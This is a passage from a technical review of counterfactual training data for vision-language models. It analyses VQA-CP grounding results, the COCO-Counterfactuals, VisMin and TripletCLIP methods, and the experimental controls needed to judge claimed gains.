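The scores by answer type complicate this conclusion. With SCR, correct hints scored 2.9 points higher than random hints on "other" questions (48.0% against 45.1%) but 4.4 points lower on yes/no questions, and these differences roughly cancel in the overall score. Correct hints may therefore have helped where an answer depends more on the image, but Shrestha and colleagues did not test whether differences within answer types were significant. With HINT, the "other" scores differed by only 0.6 points.

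Correct hints also improved grounding, though it remained poor. Even with them, the region that most influenced a correct answer was outside the three most relevant regions in 70% of cases for HINT and 80% for SCR. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with attention maps in CSS.

### Later work on visual grounding

*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) attributes these results to tests that don't require grounding, rather than to grounding being unimportant for robustness. In its framework, a correct answer should require both using the relevant region and reasoning correctly. A model with better grounding may still reason incorrectly, so its accuracy need not rise. Accuracy can also rise without better grounding if the test's questions can be answered without the relevant region.

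Researchers measured how often correct answers are badly grounded by changing which objects a model receives and observing how its answer responds. On about 15,000 VQA-CP v2 test questions, UpDn gave a correct, well-grounded answer to 14.16% and a correct but badly grounded one to 36.15%, so about 72% of its correct answers were badly grounded. The share was 78% for LXMERT, which they had pretrained from scratch to keep it from learning the test distribution. On "other" questions, UpDn's share was lower but still 61%. A gain on those questions is therefore better evidence that a model uses the image than a gain in overall accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the model does.

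Reich and Schultz then built a stricter test, GQA-AUG, using edits that change the correct answer. Instead of pixels, the models receive a list of objects with word vectors for each object's name and attributes. If the answer to a question is "cat", a program replaces the cat in the list with a dog or another animal and updates the answer. UpDn scored 40.09% on the original questions and 16.27% on the edited versions. It gave correct but badly grounded answers to only 3.70% of the edited versions.

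They also retrained the models after correcting errors in how the training data described the relevant objects. UpDn's accuracy on the edited questions rose to 64.36%, although the training data contained no counterfactual examples and the answer frequencies had not changed. On the original questions it rose only to 41.67%. If the object list contains "dog" where the answer is "cat", the model is less likely to learn to rely on the list. A failed edit creates the same kind of mismatch. Part of the gain on the edited questions may instead come from their closer resemblance to the corrected training data, since they also describe the relevant objects correctly.

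### Controls for a study of counterfactual examples

These experiments suggest three controls for any claim that counterfactual examples taught a model to use the image:

| Control | How to run it | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random edit | Use the same tool, number of edits, edit size and label changes, but choose the location at random | Any edit with these labels would have helped |
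| Equal amount of unedited data | Add as many unedited examples, sampled to match the answer frequencies of the edited set | The gain came from more training or more balanced answers |
| In-domain test of the same model | Hold out part of the training data and test on it without retraining | The model replaced one bias with another |

A random edit that keeps the new label is usually a failed edit, so the first control also measures how much failed edits matter. If random edits do as well as correct ones, either failed edits are harmless or the test can't detect the harm. The second explanation is hard to rule out on VQA-CP, so the comparison should include a test that depends more on the image, such as one with edited images.

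The second control matters because augmentation can change several things at once. MUTANT's edited examples made each pass through the data about 2.5 times as long and also changed the answer frequencies. Zhao and Jiang mention the objection that changing these frequencies defeats the purpose of VQA-CP. The change is not a flaw in itself, because counterfactual examples are meant to break the link between question and answer. But if resampled, unedited examples give the same gain, the edits are unnecessary.

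A drop in in-domain accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignores the image. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a model that used the image would lose little training accuracy, but Joshi and He's linear model lost in-domain accuracy even with perfect edits, because those edits removed a useful shortcut. The random-image baseline is a better standard. A method that reaches 55% on VQA-CP should keep more than 54% in-domain, since training with random images achieves that much without any edits.

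A method that improves both scores is more convincing still. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* compares several methods trained and tested only on "other" questions. Gradient supervision with masked images raised accuracy by 1.4 points on both the test set and in-domain data. The best random-image setting raised test accuracy by 2.0 points but lowered in-domain accuracy by 2.3. The gains from gradient supervision are small, though, and would need to be confirmed over several training runs. Researchers should also choose their settings on data other than the test set for any such comparison.

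### VQA-CP in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use VQA-CP. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) calls the two versions of VQA-CP the main benchmarks for bias in VQA models. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, describes the drop in accuracy on VQA-CP as a direct measure of shortcut learning. A large drop is a warning sign, but a model with a small drop may still use shortcuts, as the random-image baseline shows.

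In October 2026, Zhao and Jiang reported 61.94% accuracy on VQA-CP v2 with UpDn, compared with 61.72% for MUTANT in 2020. None of the 14 UpDn-based debiasing methods they list, including their own, scores above 50.44% on "other" questions, while MUTANT reached 50.78%. They also note that many papers omit the VQA v2 scores that would show a loss. Their own method lowered UpDn's accuracy on VQA v2 from 63.48% to 58.05%.

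VQA-CP is less suitable for current multimodal language models because it depends on controlling which answers a model sees in training. These models also learn from huge amounts of other data, so their answer frequencies need not match those of the VQA-CP training set. Zhao and Jiang limit their method to models trained on biased data for a similar reason.

No single benchmark has replaced VQA-CP. Researchers now often test finished models by withholding or editing the image, as in *Mirage* and *CounterCount*. Fang and colleagues instead estimated, for 2,839 items, how strongly the text favoured a particular completion. In the Gemma 3 models, a stronger preference made a correct completion less likely and could outweigh the benefit of perceiving the visual evidence.

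*Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) measures language bias by tracking how much more likely the target response becomes during training, both when the model receives the image and text and when it receives only the text. During instruction tuning, the two gains were nearly identical, which the paper interprets as strong evidence that the improvement came from the text. But much of a response, such as its grammar and style, is predictable without the image, so the gains could also be similar in a model that uses the image for the few words that depend on it.

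## Swapping a noun in caption and image: COCO-Counterfactuals

MUTANT and KDDAug needed rules or other models to answer each new question. Captioned images don't need this step, because the caption already describes what the image should show. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023) replaced one noun in a caption, generated an image for each version, and trained CLIP on the results. Human annotators matched only 73% of the images to the right caption, yet leaving out the other 27% made almost no difference to the trained model. This comparison directly tests whether faulty examples do harm, but it had little chance of detecting that harm.

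### From one caption to two

Le and colleagues started with captions of COCO photographs, such as "A small child lounges with a remote in his hand". Their program writes the second caption in four steps:

1. It finds the nouns, which here are "child", "remote" and "hand".
2. It blanks out one noun at a time and has a language model, RoBERTa, suggest the ten most probable words for the gap. This gives 30 candidate captions, and the program drops any whose new word is not a noun.
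3. It scores how similar each candidate is in meaning to the original and keeps those between 0.8 and 0.91. The upper limit should exclude near-synonyms, and the lower limit should exclude captions that describe a different scene.
4. It picks the candidate that another language model, GPT-2, finds most predictable. In this case, "toy" replaces "remote".

Stable Diffusion, a text-guided diffusion model, then generates an image for each caption, without using the photograph that the original caption describes. Because the same generator makes both images, a model cannot use artifacts common to all its images to tell which caption belongs to which image. The method that keeps the scene fixed could still leave artifacts that appear only in the second image.

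### How Prompt-to-Prompt keeps the scene fixed

If Stable Diffusion generated the two images separately, the child's face, clothes and surroundings might change along with the remote. Starting both from the same noise is not enough to prevent this, because a small change in the text can still alter the whole picture. Prompt-to-Prompt, introduced in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022), uses the same noise and also reuses the first image's attention maps when generating the second.

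At each step, the generator compares every position in the image with every word in the caption:

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Each row of Q describes an image position, each row of K describes a word, and d is the dimension of these vectors. M_ij is the weight of word j at position i. The generator computes MV, where V holds the content that each word contributes. For the second image, Prompt-to-Prompt takes V from the new caption but reuses M from the first image's generation, so the content of "toy" goes where the content of "remote" went in the first image.

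A diffusion model settles the layout of an image in its early steps. Hertz and colleagues therefore share the maps only up to a chosen step, after which the toy can take its own shape. Sharing them for too long makes edits fail. When they changed "bicycle" to "car" in a caption and shared the maps throughout, the new image still showed a bicycle.

One reason is that the maps contain more than positions. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to recognize which of ten animals or ten colours a word named, using only that word's map. It was right 98% of the time for "sheep" and 93% for "orange". The map for "remote" probably contains some information about what a remote is, which would make the toy look more like one.

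Le and colleagues describe this version of the method, but the code they used, from *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022), shares self-attention maps, which relate image positions to each other instead of to words. The classifier was much worse at identifying objects from these maps. But the maps preserve outlines, and replacing them in every layer kept so much of the original structure that it blocked the edit. Failed edits therefore remain likely when the two objects have different shapes.

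### Choosing among 100 candidates

If the two images share maps for too many steps, the edit fails, and if they share them for too few, unrelated parts of the picture change. The right amount depends on the swap, because turning a remote into a toy should leave most of the picture alone, but turning a kitchen into a field changes nearly all of it. The best setting can't be determined from the captions alone, so Brooks and colleagues generated 100 image pairs for each pair of captions, sharing maps within each image pair for a random 10% to 90% of the steps.

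Le and colleagues did the same and used CLIP to choose the best pair. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 between each image and its caption, and at least 0.7 between the two images. From the remaining pairs, they took the one with the highest directional CLIP score, a measure that originated in *StyleGAN-NADA* (2021):

score = (ΔT · ΔI) / (‖ΔT‖ ‖ΔI‖), with ΔT = E_T(C_c) − E_T(C_o) and ΔI = E_I(I_c) − E_I(I_o).

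C_o and C_c are the original and counterfactual captions, I_o and I_c are their images, and E_T and E_I are CLIP's text and image encoders. The score is 1 if the image vector moved in the same direction as the caption vector, and 0 if the two movements are unrelated.

Suppose CLIP's vectors had only two dimensions, one for how toy-like the object is and one for the colour of the child's shirt. The caption changes by (1, 0). If the image changes by (3, 1), the score is 0.95. If the shirt changes more, giving (3, 4), the score falls to 0.6, so the measure penalizes unrelated changes. But a change of (0.3, 0.1) also scores 0.95, because the formula ignores the size of the change. An edit that makes the remote slightly more toy-like can therefore score as well as a complete one.

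The score also assumes that changes in text and image align in CLIP's vector space, as *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (2023) points out. *Instruct-CLIP* (2025) notes that long captions add irrelevant information to the text vectors, though this should matter less when the captions differ by one word.

Brooks and colleagues found that this kind of selection matters when training an image editor. They trained one on more than 450,000 generated examples. When they left out the CLIP filtering, the editor preserved its input images less well, probably because it had learned to make unintended changes that the filter would have removed.

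### How many examples survived, and how many were right

Of 25,014 captions, 24,508 yielded a suitable second caption. The program generated 100 candidate image pairs for each of these caption pairs, about 2.45 million in total. For 29% of the caption pairs, no candidate passed the thresholds. The final dataset has 17,410 counterfactual pairs, or 34,820 captioned images. It probably favours swaps that Stable Diffusion can draw and CLIP can recognize.

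Professional annotators looked at each image and chose which of the two captions described it better:

| Annotators' choice | Images from original captions | Images from counterfactual captions | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right caption | 79.10% | 67.27% | 73.18% |
| Wrong caption | 8.16% | 18.43% | 13.30% |
| Neither | 10.18% | 10.74% | 10.46% |
| Both | 2.56% | 3.56% | 3.06% |

Le and colleagues suggest that the counterfactual images did worse because they had to share attention maps with the originals. Some of the difference could also come from the captions, since a program wrote one set and people wrote the other.

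A pair gives the intended contrast only if both images are right. The figures imply that between 46% and 67% of pairs meet this condition, or 53% if errors in the two images are independent. The annotators also judged one image at a time, so they did not check whether the rest of the scene stayed the same between the two images.

However, many of the mismatches are not failed edits. Le and colleagues examined 100 of them by hand:

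| Cause | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| A person or object in the caption is missing | 27% |
| Fine details are missing | 23% |
| One noun is a special case of the other | 15% |
| The annotator made a mistake | 15% |
| Wrong spatial relationship | 7% |
| Wrong number of objects | 6% |
| Both nouns are visible | 4% |
| An attribute is on the wrong object | 3% |

Sometimes the missing object is one that both captions mention. In one pair, a cat walks through a kitchen in the first image and a field in the second, as intended, but neither image shows the "eating tray" from the captions.

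A different problem occurs when one noun's meaning includes the other's. The program changed "kids" to "girls" in "Two kids in pink and purple jackets", and both captions fit the new image. Better image generation cannot fix this, because girls are also kids. Swaps between words for people in general, such as "woman" to "girl", had an error rate of about 45%.

### Training CLIP on the dataset

Le and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on different mixtures of COCO photographs and counterfactual examples, 25 times for each mixture. They tested it on retrieval, where the model finds the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. Each retrieval score below is the average of how often the correct item was among the first one, five and ten results, in both directions. They also tested recognition on six datasets, where CLIP chose between phrases such as "A photo of a dog".

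| Real examples | Counterfactual examples | Retrieval, Flickr30k | Retrieval, COCO | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.13 | 60.49 | 78.36 |
| 13,928 | 0 | 89.06 | 69.23 | 78.85 |
| 6,989 | 6,939 | 89.05 | 68.25 | 79.46 |
| 13,926 | 20,894 | 89.53 | 69.58 | 79.20 |
| 13,931 | 27,853 | 89.41 | 69.62 | 78.80 |

Replacing half the real training examples with counterfactual ones didn't change the retrieval score on Flickr30k, the out-of-distribution test, but lowered the in-domain score on COCO by a point. Synthetic images were about as useful as real ones on Flickr30k, which is valuable where captioned photographs are scarce. However, this comparison gives no evidence that the counterfactual pairing helped retrieval.

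The gain to 89.53 came with two and a half times as much training data. Le and colleagues did not compare this gain with the effect of adding the same number of real photographs, or of generated images without swapped nouns. The larger amount of data could therefore explain the gain.

Recognition accuracy did improve at equal size, from 78.85% to 79.46%. About three quarters of this gain came from CIFAR100, where accuracy rose from 63.89% to 66.67%. Accuracy changed by less than half a point on each of the other five datasets.

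| Recognition dataset | Real examples only | Half counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 89.21 | 89.45 |
| CIFAR100 | 63.89 | 66.67 |
| Food101 | 82.67 | 83.13 |
| Caltech101 | 92.77 | 92.63 |
| Caltech256 | 85.05 | 85.21 |
| ImageNet | 59.55 | 59.66 |

CIFAR100's class names were also by far the most common among the swapped nouns, appearing in 3,446 counterfactual examples compared with 28 for Food101. Le and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between this overlap and the change in accuracy from pretrained CLIP. The 18 results they used are not independent, because they came from three mixtures tested on the same six datasets. For the half-and-half mixture alone, the correlation across the six datasets is 0.58, which is not statistically significant. CLIP may have improved on CIFAR100 because it saw more examples of the relevant objects, whether or not those examples were paired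 with counterfactuals.

The clearest gain came on counterfactual examples withheld from training. CLIP's average retrieval score on these examples was 71.26% before fine-tuning, 77.03% after fine-tuning on real examples and 83.09% after fine-tuning on the same number of counterfactual ones. The test requires the model to distinguish images whose captions differ by one noun, but some of the gain may come from familiarity with Stable Diffusion's style, because it generated both the counterfactual training images and the test images.

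### Selection by CLIP

COCO-Counterfactuals used CLIP to select images, then trained CLIP on them. An image that doesn't fit its caption can pass if CLIP wrongly matches the two, and a correct image may be discarded if CLIP fails to match it. The dataset could therefore have too few of the examples that would best correct CLIP's errors.

The selection also made the dataset easier for CLIP. The pretrained models BridgeTower and Flava ranked the right caption for an image first 51% and 57% less often, respectively, than with real COCO photographs, while CLIP did so only 21% less often. Le and colleagues attribute CLIP's smaller drop to its role in making the dataset and therefore exclude it from their main comparison of pretrained models.

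This circularity does not explain all the benefit of training, though, because two models that were not used to select the training images also improved. On the withheld counterfactual examples, training on counterfactual rather than real data improved BridgeTower by 10.1 points and Flava by 5.3, compared with 6.1 for CLIP.

### Removing the mismatched images

To test whether the mismatched images did harm, Le and colleagues trained CLIP again using only counterfactual examples that annotators had matched to the right caption. All three training sets below also include about 13,930 real examples:

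| Counterfactual examples | Number | Mismatched | Retrieval, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those available for training | 27,853 | About 27% | 89.41 |
| Random sample | 20,894 | About 27% | 89.53 |
| Only those matched by annotators | 20,385 | None | 89.36 |

Comparing the second and third rows is fairer because they have nearly the same number of examples. In effect, correct images replaced about 5,600 mismatched ones, and the score fell by 0.17 points. Le and colleagues conclude that the mismatched images are not a problem for data augmentation.

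The two directions of retrieval are probably mixed up in the appendix. With only matched images, the right caption is listed as coming first for 75.91% of images, down from 78.28% with the random sample, and the right image for 77.66% of captions, up from 76.13%. Exchanging the two directions brings all six retrieval scores within 0.7 points of those for the random sample.

These numbers are evidence that it isn't worth paying people to remove mismatched images from this dataset when CLIP is trained this way and used for ordinary retrieval. They are weaker evidence that CLIP tolerates failed edits in general.

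Adding 20,894 counterfactual examples raised the Flickr30k score by only 0.47 points, so correcting a quarter of them could hardly have had a large effect. Le and colleagues report the filtered result only for Flickr30k. The held-out counterfactual examples would have been a more sensitive test, since training on counterfactual data changed the score on them by six points.

CLIP's training method may also hide the harm. Contrastive training compares each image with the captions in its batch, and Le and colleagues used batches of 128 and described no step to keep counterfactual partners together. In a randomly shuffled set of 34,820 examples, two partners would meet in the same batch about once in 270 passes through the data. In the other passes, the competing captions are mostly about unrelated scenes. An image of a child still holding a remote matches the caption about a toy much better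 than a caption about a train, so the failed edit barely matters. For the same reason, a successful edit teaches CLIP little about the difference between remotes and toys.

There are two other possible explanations. The first is that many mismatched images still showed the intended change, and the CLIP thresholds had already removed the worst failures. The second is that the remaining errors were random enough to be harmless, as in the linear classifier, where random failures did not restore the shortcut.

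A stronger control would swap the captions within every counterfactual pair, so that nearly every caption had the wrong noun for its image. If retrieval performance on Flickr30k still barely changed, the test could not detect this kind of error. If performance fell sharply, the original result would be better evidence that CLIP can tolerate a moderate share of mismatches.

### Later criticism and a re-test

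*CounterCurate* (2024) describes the dataset's images as less reliable and less challenging because Prompt-to-Prompt handles complex language poorly. It makes its own hard negatives with newer models, including GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3. Other researchers generate a new scene instead of keeping the original fixed.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RePair*, re-tested the recipe with a recent image model, Flux2-9B. They fine-tuned CLIP on 29,000 photographs from Flickr30k or COCO, with and without 145,000 synthetic examples made according to the COCO-Counterfactuals recipe. They also tested the COCO-trained models on ARO, a benchmark in which the wrong caption changes how attributes or relations apply to objects. The retrieval columns give the percentage of queries for which the correct result came first:

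| Training | Flickr30k, find caption | Flickr30k, find image | COCO, find caption | COCO, find image | ARO, attributes | ARO, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 87.87 | 74.60 | 60.54 | 44.15 | 62.6 | 51.6 |
| With COCO-Counterfactuals recipe | 87.97 | 74.64 | 60.32 | 44.55 | 61.6 | 48.7 |
| With RePair | 90.13 | 76.35 | 62.64 | 46.11 | 64.8 | 53.0 |

The COCO-Counterfactuals recipe made little difference to retrieval and lowered both ARO scores. Since it swaps only nouns, it may not teach a model much about attributes and relations. The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, and it used newly generated examples instead of the original dataset.

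RePair builds training examples from CLIP's retrieval mistakes. For example, if CLIP retrieves a photograph of several chess players for a caption about someone playing alone, an editor removes the extra players. The edited image becomes a correct match for the caption, and the unedited one becomes a hard negative. Training uses groups of three images and three captions, so that closely related items are always compared with each other.

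This direct comparison seems important. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues put the synthetic examples into the ordinary batches instead, accuracy on COCO fell from 62.64% to 61.42% for finding captions and from 46.11% to 44.36% for finding images. The 44.36% is hardly better than the result of training on photographs alone.

Errors also lowered the scores in this setting. Before editing, a language model discards cases where the supposedly wrong result fits the query, or where the original caption does not fit its photograph. Without this check, the scores were 61.98% and 44.87%. Replacing Flux2-9B with the older InstructPix2Pix editor lowered them to 61.07% and 43.86%, so image retrieval was slightly worse than with no synthetic examples. The editors differ in more than their failure rates, but the result is consistent with faulty edits doing more harm when training relies on the details those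 edits get wrong.

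## Minimal edits and free regeneration: VisMin and TripletCLIP

Swapping nouns did little to teach CLIP about attributes and relations. CLIP tends to treat a caption as a bag of words, ignoring how the words fit together, so it can confuse "bulb in the grass" with "grass in the bulb". Two methods are meant to correct this with hard negatives that change an object, an attribute, a count or a relation in both the caption and the image. In *VisMin*, Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) changed one aspect of a scene and tried to keep everything else fixed. In *TripletCLIP*, Patel, Kusumba and colleagues (2024) generated an entirely new image for each altered caption.

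Both methods raised CLIP's accuracy by 8 to 11 points on SugarCrepe, a benchmark in which a model chooses between the right caption for a photograph and a similar wrong one. VisMin did this with about 64,000 filtered pairs, and TripletCLIP with millions of unfiltered ones.

### Why wrong captions alone are not enough

Writing a wrong caption is easier than making a wrong image, so most earlier work changed only the text. NegCLIP, for example, is CLIP fine-tuned with wrong captions that a program made by rearranging the words of correct ones. Rearranging words often produces nonsense like "A window looking through the dog at his owner", which a model can reject without using the image. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, a 2025 analysis of benchmarks that use wrong captions, found that language models without access to the images matched CLIP on several of these benchmarks.

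More fluent captions reduce this problem but do not remove it. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) keeps a wrong caption only if a language model rates it about as likely as the right one, but warns that text-only bias can still remain.

Training on wrong captions can teach the same shortcut. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024), in *BIVLC*, fine-tuned CLIP on TROHN-TEXT, a set of 3.65 million wrong captions that a language model wrote for COCO photographs. They also built TROHN-IMG, which has about 296,000 of these captions, each with an image generated to match it. Their benchmark, BIVLC, adds a matching image for each wrong caption in SugarCrepe. The table shows accuracy in percent. "All correct" means the model matched both images and both captions correctly.

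| Training | SugarCrepe | Caption for photograph | Caption for generated image | Image for original caption | Image for altered caption | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained CLIP) | 76.6 | 84.3 | 89.5 | 69.2 | 82.8 | 49.1 |
| COCO only | 84.7 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 72.8 | 90.9 | 61.0 |
| TROHN-TEXT | 93.4 | 93.3 | 83.9 | 71.1 | 90.6 | 57.5 |
| TROHN-IMG | 89.4 | 92.1 | 95.3 | 81.5 | 90.2 | 69.3 |

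TROHN-TEXT gave the best SugarCrepe score, but it made CLIP worse at choosing captions for the generated images. In its training data, every caption the language model wrote was wrong, so CLIP could reduce its loss by scoring such captions low for any image. This helps on SugarCrepe, where the altered caption is always wrong, but hurts when the altered caption is correct.

With paired images, a model gains nothing by always preferring one caption, because each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other. The paired photographs in VQA v2 work the same way. Paired images also make the model choose between two similar images for a caption, which training on wrong captions never does. This probably explains why models trained on TROHN-IMG were 10 points more accurate at finding the image for the original caption than those trained on TROHN-TEXT.

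But a model could learn a new shortcut by matching generated images with machine-written captions. To test this, Miranda and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize both. The image classifier was right every time, so the generated images do carry an artefact. The caption classifiers were right only 57% to 61% of the time. Matching images and captions by these predictions got at most 26.4% of the sets completely right, compared with 69.3% for CLIP trained on TROHN-IMG. On SugarCrepe, however, the same classifiers scored 74.6% and 77.7%, about as well as pretrained CLIP.

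### How VisMin makes and checks an edit

To change an object or attribute, VisMin usually starts with a COCO photograph. Given the caption "A dog in the middle of the couch", a language model proposes changing the dog to a doll and rewrites the caption. A further prompting step removes 40% of the proposals, including synonyms and changes that would require adjustments elsewhere in the scene. A detector then marks the dog, and a diffusion model redraws only that region.

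Counts and relations need a different procedure because ordinary diffusion models are bad at controlling the number and position of objects. The language model describes a scene and specifies a box for each object, and a layout model generates a picture with the objects in those boxes. To change a relation, the program cuts out two objects, and another layout model inserts them in each other's places. To change a count, an inpainting network removes one or more objects.

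A language model then writes questions based on the edit and the caption. LLaVA, a multimodal model with seven billion parameters, answers them from the edited image. For object and attribute edits, some questions are about the edited region and others are about the background. The pipeline discards an image if the answers do not match the expected ones, and this step removed 75% of the images. The filter can catch failed edits and unintended changes, but only if a question covers them and LLaVA answers it correctly.

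### Which edits failed most

For the VisMin benchmark, people also checked the images that had passed the filter, and at least four out of five had to agree. The first check required a natural-looking image, a sensible caption and a match between the two. Only 26% passed. A later check asked whether the edit was faithful and changed nothing else, and 80% passed. The table shows the pass rates by type of edit:

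| Check | Object | Attribute | Count | Relation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image looks natural | 64% | 80% | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| Caption makes sense | 84% | 79% | 75% | 70% | 74% |
| Image matches caption | 83% | 89% | 52% | 65% | 65% |
| Edit is faithful and minimal | 81% | 79% | 81% | 78% | 80% |

Two further checks, of the edit instruction and the new caption, had pass rates of 84% and 95%. Multiplying all these rates suggests that about 4% of the generated images reached the benchmark.

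Relation edits looked unnatural most often, and count edits most often failed to match their captions. The count and relation scenes were synthetic even before the edit, so these results don't necessarily mean that moving or removing an object is harder than redrawing one. The low match rate for counts may also be due to the filter, since a multimodal model that counts badly will accept wrong images.

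The training set went through the automatic filter but not the human checks. It contains 37,017 object edits, 10,352 attribute edits, 10,050 count edits and 6,973 relation edits. If each type passed at the rates above, about 58% of the training images would look natural and 77% would match their captions. About 23% would then be mismatched, close to the 27% in COCO-Counterfactuals.

### What VisMin taught CLIP and Idefics2

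Awal and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with its usual loss but put each edited pair in the same batch as its original. The two therefore always competed, whereas in COCO-Counterfactuals they would rarely have met. They also fine-tuned Idefics2, a multimodal language model, to choose between two images for a caption or two captions for an image. The table shows how often each model matched both images and both captions correctly on the VisMin benchmark:

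| Model | Object | Attribute | Count | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| People | 83.1% | 76.9% | 86.4% | 76.2% |
| CLIP | 78.1% | 57.8% | 18.2% | 1.5% |
| NegCLIP | 80.7% | 71.8% | 42.3% | 1.1% |
| CLIP trained on VisMin | 86.4% | 75.9% | 72.3% | 1.3% |
| Idefics2 | 67.6% | 67.0% | 47.0% | 4.8% |
| Idefics2 trained on VisMin | 93.3% | 86.7% | 80.5% | 69.3% |

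CLIP improved most on counts and not at all on relations. Its relation score is far below chance because it usually scores the same caption higher for both images, as we would expect if it does not represent how the words fit together. Idefics2 improved by 64.5 points with the same relation images, so the main obstacle cannot be that these images were the least natural and the fewest. Relations may be easier for Idefics2 to learn because it processes the image and caption together.

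Some of these gains may come from editing artefacts, because the same tools made the training and test images. In the count pairs, traces of inpainting always accompany a lower number, as in *Towards Causal VQA*. Tests from other researchers show smaller gains, though their scores are not directly comparable. On CountBench, a counting test, CLIP rose from 33.7% to 49.8%, so it learned something about counting that carries over to other images. Idefics2 rose from 68.0% to 74.4% on What'sUp and from 77.3% to 80.3% on VSR, two tests of spatial relations.

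Fine-tuning also lowered scores on some benchmarks. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, fell from 75.5% to 68.2%. Idefics2 lost 5.2 points on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, but gained 0.9 on VQA v2.

### TripletCLIP's new images and its loss

Patel and colleagues judged that image editing required too much computation at their scale. They had a language model write one altered caption for each training example and a fast diffusion model generate an image from that caption. This produced about 13 million pairs, and generating the images took two days on 30 GPUs. The training experiments used 2.6 million photographs from the web dataset CC3M and 8.6 million from CC12M, each with an equal number of generated images.

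The altered captions often change several things at once. For example, "white crocus flowers in the forest" becomes "red orchid flowers in the meadow". The images differ even more, since nothing carries over from the photograph. The generated images also contain errors. When a visual question answering model checked them for details from the captions, it gave the expected answer 76% of the time.

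Let x_i be a photograph, y_i its caption, y′_i the altered caption and x′_i the image generated from it. If s is cosine similarity divided by a learned temperature, the basic loss is

L(x, y, y′) = −(1/N) Σ_i { log [ exp s(x_i, y_i) / Σ_k exp s(x_k, y_i) ] + log [ exp s(x_i, y_i) / Σ_k (exp s(x_i, y_k) + exp s(x_i, y′_k)) ] }.

The first logarithm trains the model to pick the right photograph for each caption. The second trains it to pick the right caption for each photograph, with the altered captions among the candidates. NegCLIP uses this loss alone. TripletCLIP adds the same loss with the roles exchanged:

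L_TripletCLIP = L(x, y, y′) + L(x′, y′, y).

Each altered caption is wrong for the photograph but right for the generated image, so the model can no longer succeed by rejecting all altered captions. The loss trains the model to pick an image's caption from both original and altered captions, but to pick a caption's image from only photographs or only generated images. The model therefore never has to choose between a photograph and its generated counterpart. TROHN-IMG includes this comparison because it puts all the captions and images in one batch.

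The artefact problem remains, because the original captions always go with real photographs and the altered ones with generated images. On 50,000 pairs of this kind, TripletCLIP chose the right caption for both images 92.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the baseline. Patel and colleagues attribute part of this gain to spurious correlations in the data.

### Altered captions, altered images or both

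To separate the effects, Patel and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on CC3M with different combinations. Each model processed the same number of pairs during training. The retrieval score is the average share of queries with the right result in the top five.

| Negatives used | SugarCrepe | Retrieval | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Images only | 56.3% | 9.2% | 4.5% |
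| Captions only | 61.7% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Both (TripletCLIP) | 63.5% | 16.4% | 7.3% |

Altered captions alone gave 7.6 of the 9.4 points gained on SugarCrepe. The images added less than two points there but nearly doubled the retrieval and ImageNet scores. SugarCrepe may understate the value of the images, since a model never has to choose between two of them in that test.

The generated images could also have helped by providing more training data. In TripletCLIP, each generated image and its caption form a correct pair, which doubles the number of distinct correct pairs. Another experiment gave the baseline and TripletCLIP the same number of distinct pairs, with generated images replacing half of TripletCLIP's photographs. TripletCLIP still did better on SugarCrepe but only matched the baseline at classification. This suggests that much of its ImageNet gain came from having more pairs,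 not from their being counterfactual.

With the larger CC12M dataset, TripletCLIP raised the SugarCrepe score from 63.5% to 74.5% and the ImageNet score from 19.7% to 23.3%. But it did slightly worse on Winoground, which has 400 sets of two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The share of sets it got completely right fell from 6.3% to 4.3%.

### Comparing the two methods

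| | VisMin | TripletCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Edited from the original | Generated from the new caption |
| Intended change | One aspect | One or more details |
| Check on images | Questions answered by LLaVA | None in the main experiments |
| Generated pairs used | 64,392 | 2.6 or 8.6 million |
| SugarCrepe, fine-tuned CLIP | 73.0% to 81.4% | 73.1% to 82.5% |
| SugarCrepe, CLIP trained from scratch | Not tested | 54.1% to 63.5% (CC3M); 63.5% to 74.5% (CC12M) |
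| ImageNet, fine-tuned CLIP | 75.5% to 68.2% | 63.3% to 45.9% |

The similar SugarCrepe gains suggest that minimal edits need far less data, but the comparison has serious limits. VisMin's figures come from a larger version of CLIP than the one TripletCLIP uses. VisMin's training raised the larger version's average score on single-image tests by 6.9 points and the smaller version's by 2.4. The two studies also used different captions, photographs and training settings. A fair test, which neither study ran, would use the same captions and training for both methods and vary only whether the images are edited or generated anew.

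Unplanned changes in the caption probably matter more than unplanned changes in the image. If one caption mentions white flowers in a forest and the other red flowers in a meadow, a model can match captions to images by the background and learn nothing about colour. A change that neither caption mentions, such as a different camera angle, should do less harm if it varies at random, because it then does not predict which caption is right. The generator's style does predict the right caption, and VisMin has this problem too, since its object edits pair an untouched photograph with a partly redrawn one.

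### Evidence on filtering

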